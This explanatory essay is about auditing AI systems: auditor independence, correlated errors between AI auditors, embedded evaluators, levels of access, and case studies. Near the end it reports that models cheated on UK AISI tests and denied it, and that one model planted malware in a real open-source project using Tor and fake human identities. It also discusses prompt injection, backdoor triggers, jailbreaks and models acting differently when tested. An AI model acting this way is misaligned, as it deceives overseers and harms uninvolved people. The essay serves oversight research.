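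The auditor also may not coach the company during the audit, a restriction ForHumanity describes as having "no feedback loop". If a risk register lacks reasons for its ratings, an adviser could draft a better entry, but an auditor who did so would then be assessing their own work. ForHumanity's other rules relax this restriction slightly by involving the auditor in things it may later check. A certification body that issues a warning has to name the expected remedy, and it may offer "compliance guidance" when the criteria change. It also drafts the letter by which a small firm transfers a committee's duties to one officer.

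Under ForHumanity's anti-collusion rule, advisers and auditors may not "regularly guide clients to each other excessively", because they would grow too comfortable with each other's expectations. An adviser that sent 30 of its 40 clients to one auditor would soon learn which documents that auditor accepts without much question, and the auditor would come to depend on the referrals. But ForHumanity sets no number for "regularly" or "excessively", which is odd for an organisation that wants every criterion to have a yes-or-no answer. A cap on the share of clients that one firm may send to another would be easier to enforce.

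### Advising one year and auditing the next

ForHumanity's audit manual is unclear about whether a firm may advise a company one year and audit it the next. Under its list of roles, an adviser "shall not be the auditor" for its own client, with no time limit. Its licensing terms bar a firm from providing both services to one client within a 12-month period, which implies that the firm may audit a former client once that period is over.

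The terms are also unclear about when the period starts. A firm that finished advising in December 2026 would have to wait until December 2027 if the period runs from the last day of advice, but could start its audit in January 2027 if each contract year counts separately. The longer wait makes more sense because certificates normally last 12 months, so a company that wants to stay certified would need at least one audit by somebody else before its former adviser could audit it.

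Even a year's gap between advising a company and auditing it removes only part of the problem. Suppose an advisory firm wrote the rule that a fault affecting fewer than 1% of applicants is a low risk. The company will probably still be using that rule two years later, and the firm would be judging its own work. It would be safer to bar a firm from auditing anything it helped to design for as long as the company uses it. But with few specialists in the field, a firm that advised widely would soon have hardly any companies left to audit.

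### What a second check is worth

Separation helps only to the extent that the second team makes different mistakes from the first. If each team misses 10% of faults and their errors are independent, then out of 1,000 faults, on average, the first team misses 100, the second catches 90 of those, and 10 escape.

More faults escape if the errors are correlated. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that the first and second teams miss the fault, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the teams always miss the same faults. Then:

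Pr(both miss) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The first term is the result for independent teams, and the second is the extra chance that they fail together. When *a* and *b* are both 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. A correlation of 0.5 therefore adds 0.045, for a total of 0.055. This means 55 of the 1,000 faults escape both teams, and the second team catches only 45 of the 100 that the first missed.

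Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this calculation to an AI auditor that checks another AI system and may share its "substrate", which includes the foundation model (the large general-purpose model underneath), the tools, the safety filters and the hosting. If hidden instructions in an invoice hijack a company's AI purchasing agent, they will tend to deceive an auditor that runs on a related model as well.

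Hiring more auditors of the same kind adds little. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula in which *n* auditors whose errors correlate at ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. They also cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent judges, so using auditors from different companies does not guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

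They trace the correlation to common causes. Each component the two systems share has some chance of making both fail for the same reason, and adding auditors with the same component cannot reduce the fraction of escaped faults below that chance. In the example with 1,000 faults, a common cause that made both systems miss about 5.3% of faults would account for the correlation of 0.5, if each system also independently missed 5% of the rest. Adding a second auditor with the same weakness would cut the escaped faults from 55 to 53, while replacing the first auditor with one whose errors were unrelated would cut them to 10.

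Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, using a human team, a second AI agent and the provider's logs, would surface only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The figure depends on two values they chose, 0.90 for the common-cause share of the auditing agent's misses and 0.6 for the probability that the internal team reports a fault. This is a modelled result, and real audits might do much better or worse.

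Applying the formula to two human teams is only an illustration, because Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of shared components covers AI systems, and a human reviewer shares none of those components with the software. People can still fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Later theorists explained that this can happen without any shared code because some inputs are hard for everyone.

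ForHumanity's scheme could produce shared errors of this kind. Its online university trains and examines the auditors, and its licensed advisers work from the same criteria. This makes verdicts more consistent. But if the courses don't teach that test data should resemble the real applicants, an adviser and an auditor may both overlook it, even if ForHumanity keeps them strictly apart.

### What outsiders do not know

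The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much less an outside auditor can know and still catch as many of the developers' missed faults as a better-informed reviewer. If the developers miss 10% of faults and the outsider misses 30%, but the outsider's errors are independent of the developers', 3% of faults escape both. If the better-informed reviewer misses only 10%, but with errors that correlate with the developers' at 0.5, 5.5% escape both. The outsider would have to miss 55% of faults to do as badly.

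Real faults are less evenly spread than this. Some are visible only to people who know how the developers cleaned the training data or which test results they threw away, and an outsider may miss nearly all of those. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, because any role without a counterpart goes unaudited. He also thinks that auditors need to talk to staff, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none.

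Few audit teams could meet this demand. To match the developers of a hiring tool, a team would need someone who had prepared training data, someone who had built ranking models and a security engineer, among others. ForHumanity certifies auditors through video lectures, ten-question quizzes and exams, which can teach the criteria but can't provide experience of building the system. The shortage is worse for frontier models, because most people who have built them learned how at a handful of companies. They know where to look for faults, but they probably also share habits and friends with the developers they would be checking.

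Chiodo's rule concerns expertise, however, so auditors need not share the developers' background. An auditor of training data could have learned the work in medical research, for example. Auditors could also write down the faults they expect before reading the developers' tests, so that they at least start with their own guesses.

### Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, offers a different way to give outsiders inside knowledge. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Amodei wants every frontier developer to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access so they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. This is the first step of a plan to slow AI development. The later steps are common safety standards among companies in democracies and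 coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei committed Anthropic to taking the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would see what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the best argument for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo stood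 to gain from the idea because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing holds regardless.

Amodei reserved Anthropic's right to redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but ruled out redactions made just because a finding is unfavourable. A report that explained how to defeat a safeguard would do harm, so Chiodo went too far in telling Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". The "proprietary" exception, however, could cover almost everything about how a developer trains its models. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redaction to be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one.

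Edwards also calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that evaluators who work among a company's staff may come to see things as the staff do. Chiodo describes how this could happen without bribes or threats. The auditors get a badge and a desk and have drinks with the staff on Friday nights, and before long they would be criticising people who are almost their friends.

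Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, applies this objection to METR, the non-profit evaluator that Amodei named as an example. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. He or she also rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

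Embedding evaluators in a company should make them less likely to miss faults, but it should also make the faults they miss more likely to be ones the company misses too. As an invented example, suppose embedding cut an evaluator's miss rate from 30% to 10%, and the company's own team also missed 10%. If the evaluator's errors had been independent of the team's before the move, then by the earlier formula, embedding would lower the chance of both missing a fault only if the new correlation between their errors stayed below about 0.22. The formula leaves out the chance that an evaluator finds a fault and then softens the report to protect a friend.

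### What companies have done since

Six days after the essay, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to lead an embedded testing programme. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture but says that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

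On the same day, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out what evaluators should insist on: full editorial control, no other significant commercial business with the developer, and payment that does not depend on their findings. Accenture helps other companies use AI, so whether it meets the second condition depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic.

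Evaluators' right to publish soon became contentious. In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) described talks in which Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October. They feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. Ideas discussed included having company staff watch the evaluators and banning anyone from working at two laboratories at once. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it reviews and signs off reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. So new firms, at least, do not publish free of Anthropic's editorial control.

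Two days later, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, another evaluator. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the METR team had six people and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

METR had been working inside the company since 12 August, a month before the essay. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its first assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for the work free of charge.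 METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. A team this small cannot have a counterpart for every role at a frontier developer. Apollo Research had warned in September, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that embedding might achieve little if the evaluators lacked resources.

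METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows how far redaction can go. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot check the reasoning that rests on it. Redaction was less of a problem in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted, it had left out no redacted information that mattered to its conclusions.

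There is some evidence against capture so far. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and published this disagreement. However, eleven weeks may be too short for the friendships that worry Chiodo to have much effect.

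METR's work would also be hard to fit into ForHumanity's roles. According to METR's list of its work, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. By November METR had reviewed two sections of the company's August risk report. ForHumanity's twelve-month bar would forbid this combination if the first job counted as help with compliance and the second as an audit. METR has not always wanted to be called an auditor, and its older post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything. The bar makes more sense for certificates than for research of this kind, where knowledge from one project is useful in the next. Still, an evaluator should tell readers when it is judging a safeguard it helped improve.

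OpenAI has moved more cautiously, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Several evaluators should be harder to capture than one, as long as they differ from one another. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that they do. Many of the organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum grew with money from the effective altruism movement, and the same people recur on their boards and staff lists. For example, one METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Shared funders and colleagues do not prove that evaluators make the same errors, and Bak-Coleman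 does not measure whether they do. But if the errors of four such evaluators had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the group would be only as informative as 1.6 independent evaluators, and adding a fifth with the same correlation would raise that figure by less than 0.1.

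## What auditors are allowed to see

Even an independent auditor will miss a fault if the evidence of it stays inside the developer's company. For years, most outside evaluators of the leading AI models could only query the models and read their answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that this was not enough, and later proposals for frontier audits use their categories of access.

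### The case against black-box audits

With black-box access, an auditor can choose inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training), observe the values it computes as it runs, and train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Casper and colleagues added outside-the-box access, which covers information about how a company built and uses the system, including its training data, source code and internal tests.

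Their main argument is that nobody can try every input, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 questions and it handles all of them safely. By a standard statistical rule, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1 in 1,000 questions of the same kind. If people ask it 100 million such questions a day, that rate still allows up to 100,000 daily failures. The calculation also doesn't cover questions unlike those the auditor tried.

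A black-box auditor also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the model may lack the information, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. These possibilities offer different levels of protection. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a few harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safety training. Asking the model why it refused helps little, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the process that produced them.

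The paper acknowledges that some white-box methods were immature and that people writing prompts by hand, who need only black-box access, were among the most effective attackers of language models. Several of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which stood to gain from deeper access. But an auditor with white-box access can also run every black-box test, so given enough time and money, the extra access can only add to what the auditor finds.

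*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives the best defence of black-box testing. It argues that every audit should include at least the ability to query the system, because queries give concrete evidence about the particular system under audit and work regardless of its internal design. It goes too far in saying that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. The company might give the auditor a different version from the one it sells, or adjust the system's answers to tests it knows about, and some models behave differently when tested. The two papers are compatible, since queries can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

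### Five kinds of evidence

Auditors of hiring software could use five kinds of evidence, and each can reveal a fault that the previous kind probably would not.

The auditor might start by querying the system with the same CV, with and without an employment gap. If the gap lowers the score, the auditor has found a fault that the company would be unlikely to mention in its product description.

Access to the system's internal workings could reveal a hidden trigger. Suppose someone has tampered with the model so that it gives top marks to any CV containing a particular string of nonsense. An auditor limited to queries would find that string only by luck. With the model's weights, an auditor can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the score, and follow them towards inputs that make the model misbehave. This is harder with text than with images, because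 a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. Researchers have found methods that work on text, often producing prompts that look like gibberish and that no human tester would think of, but the search can still fail.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues take the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which it did not pander, but one who can see the values the chatbot computes internally can train a simple program to predict from them whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the program fails, the chatbot probably isn't tracking the user's politics and so can't tailor its answers to them. This is not proof, because a better program might succeed.

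Auditors with access to training data and records can find illegal or abusive material that went into the model, which nobody can identify just by inspecting the weights. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used datasets that uncovered hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that earlier checks had missed. An auditor of hiring software might find that the training data consisted of past decisions by recruiters who disliked employment gaps. The auditor would then know where the fault came from and which other prejudices to test for.

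Internal test results and incident logs show what the company learned about the system after training it, and they can reveal selective reporting. If the company ran six fairness tests, failed four and published only the two it passed, the published results would be accurate, but neither they nor the training data would reveal the four failures. The logs might also show that a hospital complained in March that the system had wrongly rejected nurses, and that nobody investigated.

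Staff interviews can reveal that people don't follow the documented procedures. For example, every release form might carry the two signatures the policy requires, but the second reviewer might tell the auditor that she signs some forms without reading them. Brundage and colleagues say that a culture of corner-cutting, which can come up in interviews, may point to gaps in a company's safeguards. Staff may also mention a system missing from the documents the auditor received.

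An auditor still needs the earlier kinds of evidence. One who read every document and interviewed every employee but never ran the software could miss the drop in score that testing it with a pair of CVs would have shown.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues, including Casper, used these categories of access in a scale for audits of frontier developers. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that the paper came out alongside the launch of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage explains that the institute plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become the auditor itself.

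An AI Assurance Level (AAL) depends mostly on how much the auditor has to take on trust. The last column paraphrases the paper's examples.

| Level | Scope | Duration | Typical access | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system and the decisions about it | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents; interviews about who reports to whom | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
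| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Months at least | Grey-box access; some training data and logs; records of computing use and past incidents; interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's tests of dangerous capabilities and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | Everything the company does | Several years | White-box access to all models; all training data; any process or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size |
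| AAL-4, very high | Everything, on the assumption that the company may be cheating | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The company is complying with agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

At AAL-1 the auditor largely believes what the company says. The auditor can catch a glaring contradiction between a policy and the documents, but not a difference between the documents and what staff do. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that people in some other fields would not call this an audit.

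At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and checks that the tested model is the one customers use, which is enough to catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not lying, so competent fraud would probably succeed. At AAL-3, someone other than the auditee must pay for the audit, which should catch most concealment. AAL-4 borrows from arms-control treaty verification, and the paper suggests it might one day be used to check an agreement between the United States and China.

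The paper recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because auditors could already do it and even this level provides more evidence than a company's self-assessment. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, because an AAL-1 audit covers little beyond one system and these companies' newest systems pose the least understood risks. One definition it suggests for this group is any company that, in the past year, has produced a system within three months of the state of the art. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible, and leaves open who should eventually have to meet them.

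Cost is another reason not to ask everyone for the highest level. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the upper two levels cost several million dollars a year. But money can hardly be the main obstacle for the largest developers, since Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on embedded evaluation. Secrecy and the shortage of qualified auditors are harder to overcome.

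### Where practice stands

At the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and the best assessments reached AAL-1. One of the first to reach that level was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Developers also made testing harder by limiting how many queries evaluators could send, updating models during tests, and sometimes substituting weaker versions without notice when their servers were busy.

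Access improved in 2026. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in pilot risk assessments. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four weeks in February and March, four of these companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR also received non-public information, such as how the companies use these models internally. The exercise's length and kind of access were closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2, but METR could examine models that an audit of a public product would have missed.

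METR's later eleven-week study of the pace of research at Anthropic looks more like AAL-2 because it drew on interviews and internal records, but it was not a general audit of how the company manages risk. The best current practice therefore seems to lie between AAL-1 and AAL-2, and only a few developers take part.

Permanent access for embedded evaluators could bring Anthropic closer to AAL-3, which requires continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues suggest embedded auditors as one way to provide that monitoring. Accenture's work would still fall short of AAL-3 because Anthropic is paying for it.

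### The developers' case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and that developers should protect their training data and weights in particular.

Security is part of the case for limiting what auditors see. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and a detailed description of those safeguards could help an attacker get past them. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants assessors to show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any. It adds that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments.

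The Forum also argues that different tasks need different access. For example, a biologist might review whether a developer's test measures the ability to make a biological weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. The biologist needs the questions, the scoring rules and the reasoning behind them, but not the weights. Someone rerunning the test needs a nearly identical model and the exact prompts. Reruns are expensive, and the results may not match even if nobody has made a mistake, because models' answers vary randomly.

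These are good reasons not to show everything to every assessor. But if the developer decides what information is necessary, the auditor may be unable to follow up a fault that the developer never thought of or would rather not discuss. The Forum's report covers assessments that developers arrange to support their own safety work, and explicitly excludes broader auditing. The minimum-information rule suits that purpose better than it suits an audit the public is supposed to rely on.

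Casper and colleagues propose letting developers object to a specific request and having someone rule on the objection. Brundage and colleagues would use independent mediators and have auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company. This seems better than the Forum's rule because a developer could still protect a real secret but would have to convince someone else that it was one.

Some restrictions are outside the developer's control. Privacy law may prevent an auditor from reading training data or customers' conversations, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information. Companies also worry that an auditor with several clients will carry trade secrets between them. Casper and colleagues reply that developers' own employees may be a greater risk, because developers regularly hire from one another.

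### Secure access and legal protection

The simplest way to protect a developer's secrets is to have auditors examine them on site. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine nuclear facilities in person. An AI auditor could likewise work in a secure room at the developer's offices, on a computer that the company monitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest splitting the most sensitive material among several auditors so that none sees all of it.

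Auditors can also work remotely, through what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. The auditor writes an analysis, the developer's servers run it on the real model, and the auditor receives the result but cannot copy the weights. The auditor could first develop the analysis on a mock model. The developer has to be careful about which results it releases, because some kinds would let the auditor reconstruct the weights.

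Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its model to pass. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip, can hide the model from the auditor and the questions from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but Brundage and colleagues noted that the trials had covered only small systems not in commercial use.

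Auditors also face legal risk, which depends on whether the company has invited them. An auditor with a contract has permission to test the system, but the company could still sue over a report that damages its sales or share price. Most auditors are much smaller than the companies they examine, so fear of a lawsuit may keep them from auditing the riskiest systems.

Researchers without a contract may not even have permission to test a model. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) describes terms of service that forbid users to jailbreak a model (trick it past its safeguards), even to find out whether it is dangerous. A company could suspend a researcher's account or sue under US laws against hacking and breaking digital locks. Legal action is a plausible threat. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT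 for the case amounted to hacking.

Klyman and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, and found that none fully protected outside research. Most of the protection covered research into conventional security flaws, such as a way to break into someone's account, rather than tests of whether a model would help build a cyberweapon. Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI has since extended its protection to some safety research, after seeing a draft of the researchers' paper, and Anthropic has begun paying for reports of certain kinds of jailbreak.

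Klyman and colleagues propose two safe harbours, or guarantees for researchers who report flaws responsibly. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue them. Under a technical one, it promises not to suspend or restrict the accounts of vetted researchers. The technical promise is harder to keep because criminals can also claim to be researchers. Klyman and colleagues suggest that credible outsiders could help review applications, which would also stop a company from admitting only the researchers it likes.

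Brundage and colleagues support similar protection for auditors, but only for those who follow good practice. They warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm. Auditors would also have less reason to be careful if nobody could sue them, and ForHumanity's scheme depends on auditors being liable for false certificates.

### Making sense of the records

Chiodo's complaint about auditors receiving a million documents applies even if every document is genuine. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documents describe how a company meant a system to work, which may differ from how it works in practice. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor needs to know who is responsible for what, how staff produce a document and what incentives its writers had.

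Suppose a company hands over 40,000 test logs, 300 of which are marked W. An engineer could explain that W means a manager waived a failed test. Without the engineer, the auditor might take it for a harmless filing code, and more logs would not correct the mistake. The engineer might also mislead the auditor, so it would be sensible to ask two people separately.

An auditor can test whether a record is authentic by comparing it with something the company would find hard to falsify in the same way. If a log reports a test result, the auditor can rerun the test. The auditor can also choose logs at random, so that the company cannot prepare a clean selection. If the company had doctored 2% of its logs, a random sample of 100 would include at least one doctored log about 87% of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise it.

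A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, makes later changes to a log easier to detect because changing even one character produces a different code. If the company gives the code to an outsider on the day it writes the log, an auditor can recalculate it a year later and see whether anyone has altered the log. But this check can't show whether the log was accurate when it was written.

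Auditors have a harder time finding out whether the company has left something out. Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company has with the work it reports. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the company's records account for only 6.3 million, the other 900,000 could be idle time, poor record-keeping or a training run that nobody told the auditor about. The method is technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors working at the lower levels of assurance to take most claims about computing on trust. They also propose rewarding employees who report undisclosed computing, since those employees may know what the unexplained chip-hours were for.

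## Faults that outside review has exposed

Outsiders have found some of the best-known faults in AI systems with hardly any access. Two researchers exposed one in 2018 by querying services that anybody could buy, and a hospital's researchers exposed another in 2021 in a product the hospital already used. Each team tested the system on people the developer had neglected or measured success in a way the developer had not chosen. Outside reviews of frontier models in 2025 and 2026 relied on more privileged material, such as the models' written reasoning and confidential risk reports, but they too were mostly open-ended research and hardly resembled the pass-or-fail audits that ForHumanity describes.

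### Faces that the benchmarks left out

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. At the time, the photographs commonly used to test face software showed mostly light-skinned people. One such collection, IJB-A, came from a US government programme and covered 500 people, of whom 22 were darker-skinned women. A program could misjudge all 22 and still be correct for 95.6% of the people in the collection.

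Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They sorted the faces by skin type, using a dermatologists' scale, and counted errors separately for darker- and lighter-skinned men and women. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies on the same photographs and tested two others.

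| Company | All faces, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6% wrong | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |

Microsoft's overall error rate of 6% probably would not have alarmed anyone at the company, but it included no errors on lighter-skinned men and errors on one in five darker-skinned women.

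All three companies in the first study improved, but IBM's measured improvement was smaller than it had announced. IBM had tested a new version on different photographs and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. The gap shows how much a result can depend on who designs the test, but it does not prove that IBM's figure was wrong, because the two tests were not identical.

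Publicity may have prompted these improvements, since Amazon and Kairos, which had escaped it, did about as badly in 2018 as the others had in 2017. But nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. The named companies could also have tuned their software to a test whose contents they now knew. The figures are better evidence that the fault was fixable. An engineer at Amazon who saw only its own error rate of 31% might have blamed the limits of the technology, but Microsoft's 1.5% on the same faces makes that explanation hard to believe. An auditor with several clients can make such comparisons routinely, which is an advantage over even a very good internal team.

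### A sepsis warning that hospitals took on trust

Epic sells the software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. Hundreds of hospitals also used its program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which updated its estimate of a patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic told customers that the program had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

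*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. With the alarm set within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or two thirds. It flagged the other 843, so about seven in eight of its alarms were false. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, a benefit that a hospital would have to weigh against the roughly 6,100 false alarms.

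Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. Epic used billing codes, which record what doctors diagnosed and charged for, while the Michigan team applied clinical criteria to the patients' records. Someone who had built the program around those codes would have had little reason to question them. Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the program to the hospital, as a hospital should before using it. That is a fair point about the study, but it also means that a hospital could not expect the program, as delivered, to be as accurate as Epic had reported. In 2022, the medical news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the program and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

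This was technically a second-party check, because the researchers worked for one of Epic's customers. Other hospitals benefited only because the team published its results. Many of them could have run the same test on their own records, but could easily have assumed that Epic or another hospital had already tested the program enough. Lyons and colleagues later compared nine hospitals in one network and found that the program did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had other illnesses, a pattern that no single hospital could have found in its own records.

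### The UK's test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science department, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in one set of AISI's cybersecurity tests had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared two simulated computer networks as tests of hacking ability. Seven models attempted the challenge across 122 runs. AISI gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such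 actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The worst run started with a mistake in the instructions, which told Mythos 5 that the intended route into the network was off limits. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then detected that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and tried to plant malware in a project there for the machine to download. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 opened an account through Tor, an anonymity network, submitted the malicious code and emailed the developers while posing as a human. When an outside programmer warned them about the code, Mythos 5 created another false identity to vouch for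 it. The developers rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of harm to anyone.

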